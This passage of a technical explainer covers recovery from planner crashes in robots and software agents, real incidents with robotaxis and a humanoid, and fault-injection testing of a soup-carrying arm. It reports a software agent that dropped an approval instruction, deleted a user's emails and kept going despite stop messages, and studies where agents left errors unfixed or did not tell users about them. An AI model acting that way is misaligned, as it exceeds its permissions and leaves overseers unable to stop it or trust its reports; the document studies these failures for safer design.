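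A crash can also interrupt the saving. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that saves the state of software agents during training. It takes checkpoints only between completed actions and keeps using the previous checkpoint until every part of the new one is stored. They stopped the agents' environment at random moments in 593 test runs, and every run ended in the same state as an uninterrupted one. In 63 of them, no checkpoint was ready, so the run started again from the beginning. The tests involved no robot, and the system's guarantee excludes devices and anything else outside the container in which the agent's programs run, so it would not cover the pot or the arm.

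### Choosing a checkpoint that is still valid

The newest checkpoint is sometimes the wrong one to restore. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) distinguish the newest saved state from the newest state that current evidence and rules still allow the agent to use. In their example, an agent saves an approved document and then a later draft that fails a check. If the agent crashes, a system that always restores the latest version returns to the failed draft.

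The study used 4 scripted cases and 20 with real files in which the newest version was not allowed. Restoring the latest version was therefore wrong every time. The agent then repaired the document in every case, so a test of only the final result would have missed the error. A robot may have no chance to make such a repair. If its arm resumes from a checkpoint that wrongly lists a pot of hot soup as empty, it may tip the soup over someone before a later step corrects the record.

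A system may have no safe next action even when its checkpoint is valid. Zhang and Liu varied the conditions at the moment of failure in a further 36 software runs. In 24 of them, either the evidence for the checkpoint had expired or the checkpoint was sound but an outside action had an unknown result. The system correctly refused to continue in all 24 and correctly continued in the other 12. Because the researchers supplied the rules and facts, the runs show that software can enforce such a policy, but not that it can work out which records to trust. For the arm, an unconfirmed pour is an outside action with an unknown result, so the planner should not pour again until it has checked the bowl.

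Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested what happens when an agent returns to an earlier checkpoint, again without a robot, on 82 software engineering tasks. Without rewinding, the agent succeeded at 62% of the tasks with GPT-5.4. When it could restore both its context and its files to an earlier point, keeping a short note on what had gone wrong, it succeeded at 88%. When the system restored the context but left the files as they were, the agent succeeded at only 44%.

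A robot that reloads an old planner context is in much the same position as the agent in that last test, because its memory returns to an earlier state while the kitchen stays as it is. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists three conditions for physical rollback: the progress is reversible, the robot can identify a valid return point, and moving back is physically feasible. Carrying the pot back to the stove may meet all three. Removing the salt from the soup meets none, so the arm has to continue from the kitchen's present state and use the checkpoint only as information about the past.

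### Continuing from the present state

*Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains* (Schlesinger, Guha and Biswas, 2024) tests RoboRepair, an early version of this idea for language-model robots, on simulated errands. A language model writes the robot's program, and if an error or a person interrupts the program, the model writes a second one that starts from the current situation. The model receives a trace of the places the robot has visited, the object it is carrying, the answers people have given and the objects it has seen. In one errand, a robot collecting expense reports skips the offices it has already visited and deals first with the report in its hand.

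With GPT-4o, RoboRepair completed 57% of runs across eleven tasks, compared with 16% for a system without recovery programs. The comparison favours RoboRepair because in eight of the tasks a person interrupted with new instructions that the other system could not use. Each task also had only one interruption and a fairly obvious way to continue.

The trace lists an office as visited once the robot arrives. If the robot crashed after arriving but before picking up the report, a program that skips visited offices would miss that report. Separate entries for "begun" and "confirmed" would prevent this.

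Senthilkumaran, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *REMM*, went further and let a real robot stop counting a step as complete when the evidence for it no longer held. Their system keeps a permanent history of events and a separate list of what current evidence supports. It links each completed step to the physical fact that justified it. For example, "the block has been delivered with the bowl" depends on "the block is in the bowl". If someone takes the block out, the history still shows that the robot put it in, but the delivery no longer counts as complete. The system then schedules a repair based on where the objects are now, and the robot begins it only after finishing its current skill and coming to a standstill.

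The system accepts a change from its cameras only after two separate observations agree, each with a confidence of at least 0.8. It never removes a fact just because the cameras don't see an object, since something may be blocking the view. For the arm with the pot, the planner should not record the delivery as failed simply because a cook is standing between the camera and the counter.

In tests where people disturbed the task, the robot's average progress was 91%, compared with 57% for the best competing method. The whole study had only 51 trials, and operators assisted in some. The robot's memory stayed intact throughout, so the trials measured how well it handles a changed scene, not a planner restart.

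### How well current agents repair their own mistakes

A restarted planner may find that the job went wrong before the crash. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 real mistakes made by software agents and had 12 models continue from just after each one. The tasks involved customer service, personal apps and similar software, but no robots. The study tested each model with no help, with a notice that an earlier action was wrong, with the location of the mistake, and with a repair plan.

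The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and 27% with a plan. Across all models, the rates were 2% and 5%. Telling models that they had made a mistake, or where they had made it, made almost no difference for most of them. These rates include mistakes that nobody could have repaired. When the mistake was known to be fixable, the best model recovered in 54% of cases with a plan.

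Completing a task did not reliably mean that the original mistake had been fixed. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the mistake in place, sometimes including a duplicate payment. Dokme and colleagues separately analysed 30 mistakes. For nine of them, they could identify the exact moment when repair became impossible, and each time it was the mistaken action itself. Preventing mistakes of this kind, such as salting soup twice, requires a check before the action.

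For this reason, the arm's software should restart the planner with the specific conflict and a tested repair, such as "step 4 is unconfirmed; weigh the bowl before pouring", rather than only a general message that something went wrong.

### Automatic resumption and measured switch conditions

OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, resumes interrupted work by default. According to OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, it looks for unfinished sessions a few seconds after starting up, then sends each agent a message to continue from the stored transcript, with "no manual intervention" needed.

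The platform has some sensible safeguards. It checks that the end of the transcript is safe to continue from, and if it isn't, the agent asks the user to send the request again. It tries to recover up to three times, and it doesn't resume work by subordinate agents that stopped more than two hours ago. It also delays planned restarts for up to five minutes so that current work can finish. A robot builder could copy this last rule by postponing planned restarts of the planner until the pot is on a surface.

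But the documented checks cover only OpenClaw's own records, which is reasonable for conversations but much less so for a moving machine. If a robot used the same procedure, its transcript might end with an order to carry the pot to the counter, and the planner would continue the trip without first checking the pot. A two-hour limit would also be far too long in a kitchen, where somebody can step into the robot's path within seconds.

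*ELEVATE* (Liu, Corcodel and Zhao, 2026) describes much stricter rules for changing controllers on a four-legged robot with an arm. To reach a high shelf, the robot walks to a wall, rears up with its front feet against it, reaches with the arm and comes down again. Each stage has its own controller. The software allows a switch only after the robot has met every condition for a set time.

| Switch | Measured conditions | Time held |
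|---|---|---|
| From walking to rearing up | 12 to 20 cm from the wall; facing it within 0.10 rad (about 6°); body stopped; arm in its home pose | 1.0 s |
| From rearing up to reaching | Joint speeds below 1.5 rad/s | 0.5 s |
| From reaching to coming down | Arm command off; arm in its home pose; stance held; joint speeds below 1.5 rad/s | 0.5 s |
| From coming down to walking | Tilt at most 0.20 rad (about 11°); every joint speed below 1.0 rad/s | 0.3 s |

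Only one controller moves the joints at a time. If the robot doesn't meet the conditions, the current controller keeps control and the software logs the refusal. The hold time matters because a single reading can meet the conditions by chance. A swinging arm, for example, has zero speed for an instant at each end of its swing.

A coding agent chose the conditions and tested the resulting programs in simulation. The real robot then took objects from a rack in 18 of 20 trials and placed them there in 16 of 20. The trials did not compare hold times or include a planner restart, so they don't show that these values are the best or would suit another machine. The useful part for the arm is the form of the rule, which requires a measured machine state to hold for a set time before control changes.

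### The arm's return

Suppose the arm stopped gently after its planner failed. It is now 26 cm past the position in its last checkpoint and 74 cm from the obstacle. The planner comes back after 20 s.

The arm should stay still while the new planner catches up, and the lower layer should accept commands only from that planner. Otherwise, an old planner process that had stalled but not died could resume sending commands. Belayer shuts down the old process for this reason. On the arm, each planner could receive a session number when it starts, and the lower layer would reject any command with an older number.

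The arm then *observes again*. It reads its joint angles, the gripper's width and the weight it is carrying, and takes new camera images of the path, the counter and the line. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a robot that has dropped something. The robot moves its arm to get a clear view, finds the object again, grasps and lifts it, and checks the gripper's width to confirm the grasp. It carries the object to a point near the destination and checks again before the learned policy resumes the task.

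Next, the software compares the observations with the checkpoint. Good measurements should override the checkpoint on where objects are now, but the goal and the rules should still come from the checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | New observation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the pot, 3.4 kg | 3.4 kg | Go on to the next check |
| Holding the pot, 3.4 kg | 3.1 kg | Treat the floor as wet and tell someone |
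| Holding the pot, 3.4 kg | No weight | Withdraw "pot held" and look for the pot |
| Pot delivered | The camera can't see the pot | Look from another angle before changing the record |
| Salt begun, not confirmed | Nothing useful | Ask the cook |

Once the conflicts are resolved, the planner can propose its next step. The switch might require that the joints are still, the weight is steady and nobody is near the path for 1 s. That also gives the soup time to slosh across the pot and back about twice. Neural Simplex's simpler rule tests only distance from danger, which would not be enough here.

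The first new command must match the arm's current pose and speed. If the planner's software starts from the pose in the checkpoint, the first setpoint will be 26 cm behind the arm, and the joint controller will either jerk the pot backwards or stop with an error. The software should read the arm's current pose, use it as the first setpoint and plan the new path from there.

If the arm never fully stopped, the new path should also start at the arm's current speed and change it gradually. If the arm is still moving at 0.25 m/s and the new path begins at rest, the arm would have to drop to zero within one command. That would jolt the pot, as freezing does when a buffer runs out.

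Finally, the arm moves the first 20 cm at 0.1 m/s, slow enough to stop gently within 1 cm. This takes about 2 s, which gives the software time to check that the weight stays constant and the arm is following its path. People nearby also have time to notice that it is moving again. If both checks pass, the arm can return to 0.5 m/s.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure. After the robot repairs a scene, a vision-language model compares the scene with images from the start of the task. If the scene is ready for another attempt, the robot returns to its home pose and restarts the task policy. This avoids resuming from an unfamiliar pose, but it suits tasks that can start over with an empty gripper, and an arm holding a full pot would first have to put it down.

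### When a person has to decide

The arm should hand the decision to a person when sensors can't show whether an unrepeatable action happened, when the record and the scene still conflict after a second look, or when the next step depends on an unclearly worded rule. It should also do so after repeated failures. Gao and colleagues want limits on force, travel, retries and time, with the robot stopping or asking for help when it reaches one. Recova calls an operator when it has no suitable repair or its repair fails. After two such interventions in a row, the operator performs the whole next attempt.

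A robot that asks for help doesn't necessarily need constant supervision. One operator could watch several of Recova's robots, which also learned from the operator's demonstrations. On one task, the share of attempts that needed a person fell from 87.5% in the first round of training to zero in the fourth. This is encouraging for failures that recur, but a rare failure will still need a person the first time it happens.

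Zhang and Liu propose a handoff package that contains the recovery point, the relevant work, the intended next action and any unresolved questions. They did not test it. For the arm, the person would need to see:

- a live view of the pot, the path and the line, beside the last image from before the stop;
- the last confirmed step, the unconfirmed one and the age of both entries;
- what the gripper is holding, its weight and how long the arm can keep holding it;
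- the rules in force, in their original wording;
- the next movement the planner proposes, drawn on the live view.

The question should also be specific. A cook can answer "Did you see the arm add salt?" more reliably than "Continue?", which is easy to say yes to without thinking. If the cook doesn't know either, tasting the soup will show whether the salt was added.

Conventional software should assemble this information from the checkpoint and the sensors, because the planner may not mention a problem. In Dokme and colleagues' customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the mistake in 74% of runs without a repair plan. No other model did so in more than 6%, even after being notified that it had made a mistake.

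A person who steps in also changes the scene. The cook may take the pot, add water or move the bowl while deciding, and the checkpoint won't include these changes. The lower layer should keep blocking the planner's commands while the cook is handling the arm or its load. When the cook hands control back, the arm has to observe the scene and repeat the comparison, even if the planner has been running the whole time.

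## Incidents with deployed machines

The experiments with delayed policies never permanently shut down a policy while an arm was carrying something, so this section looks at failures outside the laboratory. In four recent incidents, a fleet of cars, a humanoid robot or a software agent appears to have lost a link, timely help or an instruction. Such cases can show that a failure happens and how it unfolds, but not how often, because a hundred cars stuck on main roads make the news and an arm that stops quietly in a warehouse probably doesn't. None of the four involved a language model losing its context while moving a robot, and the closest case, a deleted inbox, didn't involve a moving machine.

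### Wuhan: a hundred cars stopped in traffic

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The taxis belonged to the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service. A traffic police officer said there were at least 100, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Police reported no injuries, though online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis.

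*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes the account of a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road that evening. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. About half an hour later, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The doors worked, but he stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

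FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes another passenger's account. The car hesitated as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. Its screen showed a driving system fault and a notice that staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent in under 20 seconds and got out.

The first passenger's car pulled off the main carriageway, but only after the SOS system had responded. This suggests that its motors, steering and at least some of its driving software still worked. If so, the car could have left the traffic lane instead of stopping in it, and its stop fell short of the minimal risk condition that Smith would expect.

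The cause is still unconfirmed. Police gave only a preliminary finding of system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's backend than suffered a fault in the driving software. By July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) was presenting a broken cloud link as the established cause, without naming a source. A lost connection is plausible and fits the message in the car, but a faulty software update or bad map data could also have stopped many cars at once.

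A city transport official said on 2 April that the findings would become public. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause. A late-November article on the service, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), does not give a cause either.

If the cars did lose their cloud link, they stopped because a signal disappeared, even though they could probably still drive. They would have detected the loss correctly, and the mistake would have been the earlier decision to have them stop when it happened. The drone with the resent setpoint failed in the opposite way, because its heartbeat continued after its application had crashed.

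Regulators acted well before any explanation appeared. *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Star, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes a freeze on new permits for level 4 vehicles. Companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities, and local governments had to review their own safety arrangements. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China was granting permits again by late July. Service took longer to return in Wuhan, where passengers could order cars in a few outer districts in August, but Baidu was still running road tests in one district in November to prepare for a staged return of commercial service.

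A new mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, deals with lost links more directly. Drafting began in 2025, so it did not begin as a response to Wuhan. 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports that the standard covers level 3 and level 4 vehicles and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) reports that an April proposal allowed remote help with collisions, malfunctions and passengers' requests. According to 王's *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (2026), the June draft said that cars must not depend on remote assistance to drive and must use their own systems to stop safely if communication fails. How much this requirement would have changed in Wuhan depends on whether a stop in a fast lane counts as safe.

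### San Francisco: cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and in a difficult situation they can also request advice from a remote team. The remote helper sends the car a signal about the safest action but doesn't steer, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

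Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up and answers came late. Cars waited at intersections, and some stopped in the middle of them. One resident counted five cars at one intersection.

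Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to remove the cars. Waymo suspended the service that evening, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed the next afternoon.

Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' cellular connection to the remote team. Waymo mentions only the surge in requests, though a weak network could have added to the delay. Waymo's account is better evidence than the experts' suspicion because the company can see its own request queue, but Waymo also has an interest in how the incident is portrayed. Its post doesn't include the number of requests, how long the cars waited or how many got stuck, so the 7,000 successful crossings aren't enough to calculate a failure rate.

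### Why remote help runs out

The cars in San Francisco still had working sensors and driving software, but human attention ran short. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly this can happen.

Suppose *N* cars share a team that can answer *μ* requests a minute. Each car drives for an average of *T* minutes before it needs an answer and then stands still for *W* minutes until it gets one. When the team is fully occupied, *μ* cars complete this cycle every minute, so *N* = *μ*(*T* + *W*). The average wait is therefore

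*W* = *N/μ* − *T*

and the number of cars standing still is *μW*. If the formula gives a negative wait, the team can keep up and no lasting queue forms.

In an invented example, a fleet of 1,000 cars has ten helpers, who each take 30 s per request and together answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every two hours, which is well within the team's capacity. In a blackout, each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving. The average wait rises to 30 minutes, and 600 cars are stopped at any moment.

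| Change during the blackout | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 min | 600 |
| Twice as many helpers | 5 min | 200 |
| Half the cars parked out of traffic | 5 min | 100 |
| Each car asks a third as often | No lasting queue | Few |

The formula doesn't account for requests that bunch together by chance, which cause short waits even when the team has spare capacity, or for the way stopped cars make the problem worse. Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car at the back of such a jam can't move until the one in front does, even after a helper answers its request, so helpers may need to handle requests in a particular order. Traffic may also have changed by the time a late answer arrives, so the car has to check the scene again before it acts.

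Waymo reduced *N* by parking its fleet. A later software update should increase *T* by giving the cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo says the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. A rule that suits a small fleet can therefore overwhelm its helpers once the fleet grows, even if the rule and the cars stay the same.

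Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune and argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The arithmetic in the example supports this, because parking half the cars shortens the wait as much as doubling the number of helpers. A company can probably park the cars sooner than it can find ten more trained people, but this works only if the cars can park without help.

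Physical help is even scarcer. To clear 100 stopped cars in two hours, the crews in Wuhan would have had to clear one every 72 seconds. In San Francisco, police and other responders ended up moving robotaxis themselves. At a hearing in March, the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, said that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

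The same problem would affect robots that share a planner. One operator can look after 20 kitchen arms if they fail at different times. If the planner service crashes, all 20 may need someone to check their loads at the same time. If each check takes two minutes, the last arm waits 38 minutes for the operator. Each arm should therefore put its pot down without help before it starts waiting.

### Computex: a humanoid that folded on stage

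In 2026 the chipmaker Qualcomm presented a computer for robots at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei. A humanoid from Neura Robotics, running on the same hardware, carried the device on stage on a glass tray. Seconds after the presenter picked up the device and continued his talk, the robot collapsed beside him, and he spun out of the way. Stagehands covered the robot and carried it off.

*Qualcomm-powered robot collapses spectacularly on stage during company's keynote* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports Qualcomm's explanation of the incident. The company said a "brief communication glitch" triggered a fault, which started a controlled shutdown. It said the robot then lowered itself to its knees in a "safe-collapse" designed to protect its surroundings, and that the safety systems worked as intended.

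This statement is the only evidence for the trigger, and it does not identify the link that failed or give the length of the glitch. The description of the fall is also doubtful, because the article describes a backbend and TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026) also describes the robot folding backwards on itself. The robot may have reached its knees and then tipped over, but in that case the sequence did not end in a stable pose.

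Whether a collapse was a reasonable response depends on which link failed. If the robot had lost contact with an outside computer, its own balance controller could have kept it standing, which would have been much better. If the glitch was between the balance controller and the motors, there may have been very little time to react. For a robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, an uncorrected lean roughly doubles every 0.2 s. A fault that would only briefly delay an arm on a bench could therefore make a humanoid fall.

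The robot had also carried a glass tray earlier in the same demonstration. If it had been holding an open pot of hot soup when it collapsed, the soup could have scalded the presenter. A controlled fall is not a safe state for every load, so a humanoid that carries soup needs a way to get rid of the pot before it falls, or enough backup power and control to stay upright until a person takes the pot.

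### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, attributed the last incident to a lost instruction. In February 2026 she described how a software agent had deleted emails from her inbox. She had told it to wait for her approval before acting. That instruction disappeared when the agent compacted its context, and the agent started deleting emails. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she reached the computer and stopped it there.

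No machine was moving, and the diagnosis is Yue's own. The diagnosis is credible because some agents in Wang and colleagues' email experiment also began deleting emails only after compaction. The experiment supports Yue's explanation for the lost instruction, but it does not show why the stop messages failed.

For a robot, those messages are the more worrying part of the incident. A message to an agent has an effect only if the model reads it in time and follows it. If the cook types "stop" to the arm's planner and the planner makes its next decision 5 s later, the arm could travel 2.5 m in the meantime, and the obstacle is only 1 m away. A stop button wired to the lower layer can start the brakes almost at once, regardless of what state the planner has lost.

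## How to test recovery

A builder can test how the arm with the pot reacts to losing its planner by causing the loss on purpose. In this method, called *fault injection*, the tester disturbs one component or signal while the machine is working and records what happens. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, reports that engineers often combine fault injection with long simulations, repeated scenarios and trials on real robots.

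### Where to inject the fault

In a full simulation, software simulates the arm, the pot and the kitchen. The tester can simulate a thousand dropped pots, starting every run from exactly the same state. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator whose fault injector sets the type, onset, severity and duration of a failure, such as a joint that suddenly goes limp. The simulator measures the consequences by contact force.

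A simulation can give misleading results because of what it leaves out. *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) tested robot planners on 39 household tasks in a text-only world and again in a simulator with motion and camera images. The text-only world allowed about eleven times as many tests an hour, but only 57% of the runs that succeeded there also succeeded in the simulator.

Results in simulation can also differ from those on a real arm. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) blacked out or froze one of a robot's cameras. When the camera overlooking the scene was blacked out, one policy succeeded in 29% of simulated runs but in nine of ten runs on a real arm, which had a different task. Frozen images pushed the simulated arm towards its joint limits but did not consistently do so on the real one.

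A builder can also connect the real control software to a simulated machine. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) describes such a setup for a surgical robot, in which an injector sets a wrong position or gripper angle for a chosen number of milliseconds. This setup exposes wrong timeouts and mishandled bursts of old messages because it runs the same code as the real arm. The timing is realistic only if the software runs on the arm's own computer.

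Only tests on the full hardware can show whether the brakes let the arm sag or whether the soup spills. Hübel and colleagues interrupted a walking robot nine times while it was moving. The commanded speed reached zero after a median of 19 ms, although the body took longer to settle. When the robot continued, the planner's next action came 3.2 to 3.9 s after the interruption. The planner was running throughout, so these trials show that the robot can stop locally without waiting for the planner, but they don't show how it recovers from a planner crash.

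| Setting | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Rare combinations, wrong decisions, rough contact forces | Real software timing, brake wear, sloshing the model leaves out |
| Real controller, simulated machine | Wrong timeouts, slow restarts, conflicts between old and new commands | Sagging joints, a slipping gripper, spills |
| Full hardware | Actual stopping distance, grip and spills | Rare failures, because trials are slow and some are too dangerous |

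For hardware trials, the tester should fill the pot with cold water, build the obstacle from foam and put a mannequin in the cook's place.

### What robot studies have found

The published test closest to the arm's problem comes from Mirus, Pasch and colleagues (2024), in *A generic approach for reactive stateful mitigation of application failures*. They deleted the motion-planning program of a simulated arm while it was moving between set positions. Their monitor had to detect that messages had stopped, restart the program and return it to the task. They divide recovery time into the time taken to detect the failure, restart or reconnect the software container, start the program and restore its state, which is useful because each part has a different remedy. However, the test used a conventional planner rather than an AI controller, and the arm wasn't carrying anything.

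In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger campaign on simulated arms, with 200 runs for each of eight kinds of fault. The faults included delaying one arm's commands and releasing an object before the other arm was ready to take it. Of the 1,600 runs, 699 broke a safety rule, and another 370 failed the task without an observed violation. Early release broke a rule in every run. In a separate comparison, 82 runs completed the task despite a violation, so a tester who counts only completed tasks will miss some violations.

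Each faulty run had a control in which the injector was present but changed nothing, and no control led to a false safety report. Even so, five different faults, from a changed friction setting to a delayed arm, each led to violations in 67 or 68 of their 200 runs. These similar counts may mean that the task and the policy affected the violation rate more than the fault did. For the arm, the tester should therefore compare each fault's violation rate with the rate in matching runs without a fault.

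The tester also has to check that the fault took place as intended. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) requested up to 1.5 s of sensor lag on a simulated arm that moved a block. The simulator had stored only 0.5 s of past observations when the planner requested one, so the lag was 0.5 s at every setting. The arm succeeded in all 15 of these runs with a language-model planner. Without a measurement of the actual lag, this would have looked like evidence that the arm could tolerate 1.5 s.

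Even a fault that takes effect may be harmless at that moment. In Tian and colleagues' main campaign, the policy encountered the intended hazard in only 77% of runs. If the tester deletes the cook's rule but nobody stands near the line, the arm will pass the test without needing the rule.

### A drone test with a hidden fault

*AI Flight Integrity Observer*, a developer's post on a robotics forum, describes a monitor for drones that take setpoints from an outside computer. The monitor compares the timing of the setpoints with the drone's reported movement. The developer tested it on a simulated drone flying in a circle with PX4 flight software, and added up to 300 ms of lag to imitate an overloaded AI model.

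| Added lag | Monitor's output | Irregularity in setpoint timing (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | No warning | 51 ms |
| 30 ms | No warning | 57 ms |
| 80 ms | No warning | 64 ms |
| 150 ms | Warnings throughout | 119 ms |
| 300 ms | Warnings and stale-stream errors | 277 ms |

The monitor had no access to the injected value. With access, it could have scored perfectly by warning whenever the value passed 100 ms, without examining the setpoints, but the value would not be available on a real flight. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) describes the same precaution for a robot hand, whose controller receives no label or setting from the fault injector. On the arm, the injector's log should also stay out of the planner's context, and the people who score the videos should not know which fault each one contains.

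The drone results come from one simulated mission, and the warning level could lie between 80 and 150 ms. The warnings also depended mostly on irregular timing. A steady lag would not change the spacing between setpoints, so a monitor for the arm should also check when the camera captured the image used for each command. At 0.5 m/s, the pot moves 4 cm from where the camera saw it during an 80 ms lag, and 15 cm during a 300 ms lag.

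### A test plan for the arm

The plan crosses six faults with five phases of motion, which gives 30 combinations.

| Fault | How to cause it | What still looks healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Process killed | End the planner's process without warning | The policy's commands, for a while |
| Process frozen, heartbeat alive | Suspend the part that runs the model but not the part that sends the heartbeat | The heartbeat |
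| Old command repeated | Block new commands and resend the last one at the usual rate | Message rate, format and limits |
| Context truncated | Delete the oldest half of the planner's text | Every timing signal |
| Summary missing one rule | Substitute a summary without the rule about the line | Every timing signal |
| Restart with an outdated checkpoint | Kill the planner and restart it from the record of an earlier step | Every timing signal, once the planner is back |

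The tester should run the first three faults on the policy as well.

The same fault can be harmless in one phase of a task and serious in another. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, one policy succeeded in 21% of runs when the wrist camera went black at the start and in 77% when it went black after the gripper had closed. But after the gripper had closed, the robot could also drop the object, and a version of the policy without joint-position readings did so in 29% of runs with the later blackout.

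*Imagining Recovery* (2026) measures the length of each phase in 20 clean runs, then injects faults at 30%, 55% or 75% of that length. The carrying phase begins when the object has risen by 1 cm. Tests of the arm could use similar physical triggers.

| Phase | Trigger | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The gripper is 10 cm from the pot | The arm knocks the pot off the stove |
| Grasp | The grip force begins to rise | The arm lifts a pot it only half holds |
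| Carry | The pot has risen by 1 cm | The pot hits the obstacle, spills or crosses the line |
| Pour | The pot has tilted by 10° | The soup keeps flowing, or the arm pours it twice |
| Release | The counter begins to take the weight | The gripper opens early or pulls the pot back up |

Some failures appear only when two things go wrong. *ROS Rescue* (2019) tests a recovery system for common robot software, including a case where a second program crashes while the central one is still down. The planner's restart needs a similar test, in which someone moves the pot or the policy crashes before the planner returns.

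To measure whether two faults make each other worse, the tester needs the violation rate under four conditions. Liu and Thapa Magar calculate the extra risk as

extra risk = *R*(both) − *R*(first only) − *R*(second only) + *R*(neither)

If the rates for the arm were 20%, 4%, 3% and 1%, the combination would add 14 percentage points beyond the two separate effects.

### Aiming at rare moments

Suppose a job takes 30 s and a planner crash causes harm only during one 50 ms interval, such as the gap between finishing a pour and saving the confirmation. A crash at a random time has a 1 in 600 chance of falling in that interval. After 300 random crashes, there is still a 61% chance that none has. The tester would need about 1,800 crashes for a 95% chance of hitting the interval at least once.

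In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) showed that random fault injection can miss dangerous faults in self-driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Over several weeks, 5,000 random injections caused no safety hazards. Their targeted method then took less than four hours to select 561 faults that it predicted would be dangerous, and 460 of them caused hazards when injected. All 460 were in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. Random timing explained only part of the difference, because many random faults also disappeared before they could affect the car's controls.

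The method compares the clear distance around the car with its stopping distance. It looks for moments when the car still has room to stop but a predicted fault would use up that room. In one example, the injector increases the throttle only after another car changes lanes and cuts the spare distance from 20 m to 2 m.

About 7% of the random injections made the computer crash or hang. Jha and colleagues expected the car's backup systems to handle these crashes and hangs, but for the arm they most need testing. The tester should cut off commands to the arm when it has 35 cm of clear space left. This gives the arm 0.2 s to react before it has to begin its gentle stop.

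The tester can also use saved records to choose when to crash the planner. *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (2018) tests file systems by simulating a crash after each point where a program has made its data permanent, which keeps the number of cases small. On the arm, the tester can kill the planner immediately after it records each intent and each confirmation. The file-system method skips crashes in the middle of an operation, but the arm's tests must include them because soup keeps flowing between two records.

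Targeted tests are good for finding flaws in a design, but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Jha and colleagues produced 460 hazards in 561 attempts using faults chosen for their danger, so their result doesn't show how often a car would fail on an ordinary trip.

### What to measure

The tester should fix these definitions before the first trial.

| Measurement | Definition for the arm |
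|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time from the injection to the lower layer's first record of a fault, on one clock |
| Distance travelled | Distance the pot moves between the injection and standstill |
| Load kept or dropped | Whether the gripper loses the pot, and how much soup spills |
| Peak force | Largest contact force, leaving out the normal grip and the counter's support |
| Wrong resumption | A step after the restart that repeats finished work, skips unfinished work or follows the wrong goal |
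| Rule broken after resumption | Any moment when the pot is beyond the line while someone is there |
| Needless stops | Stops per hour in runs without a fault |

The measured distance should come from the machine's actual movement, not its commands. Mirus and colleagues showed why by making a simulated vehicle stop while its software still indicated that it was sending valid speed commands. An outside camera tracked markers on the vehicle so a monitor could compare the vehicle's movement with the commands.

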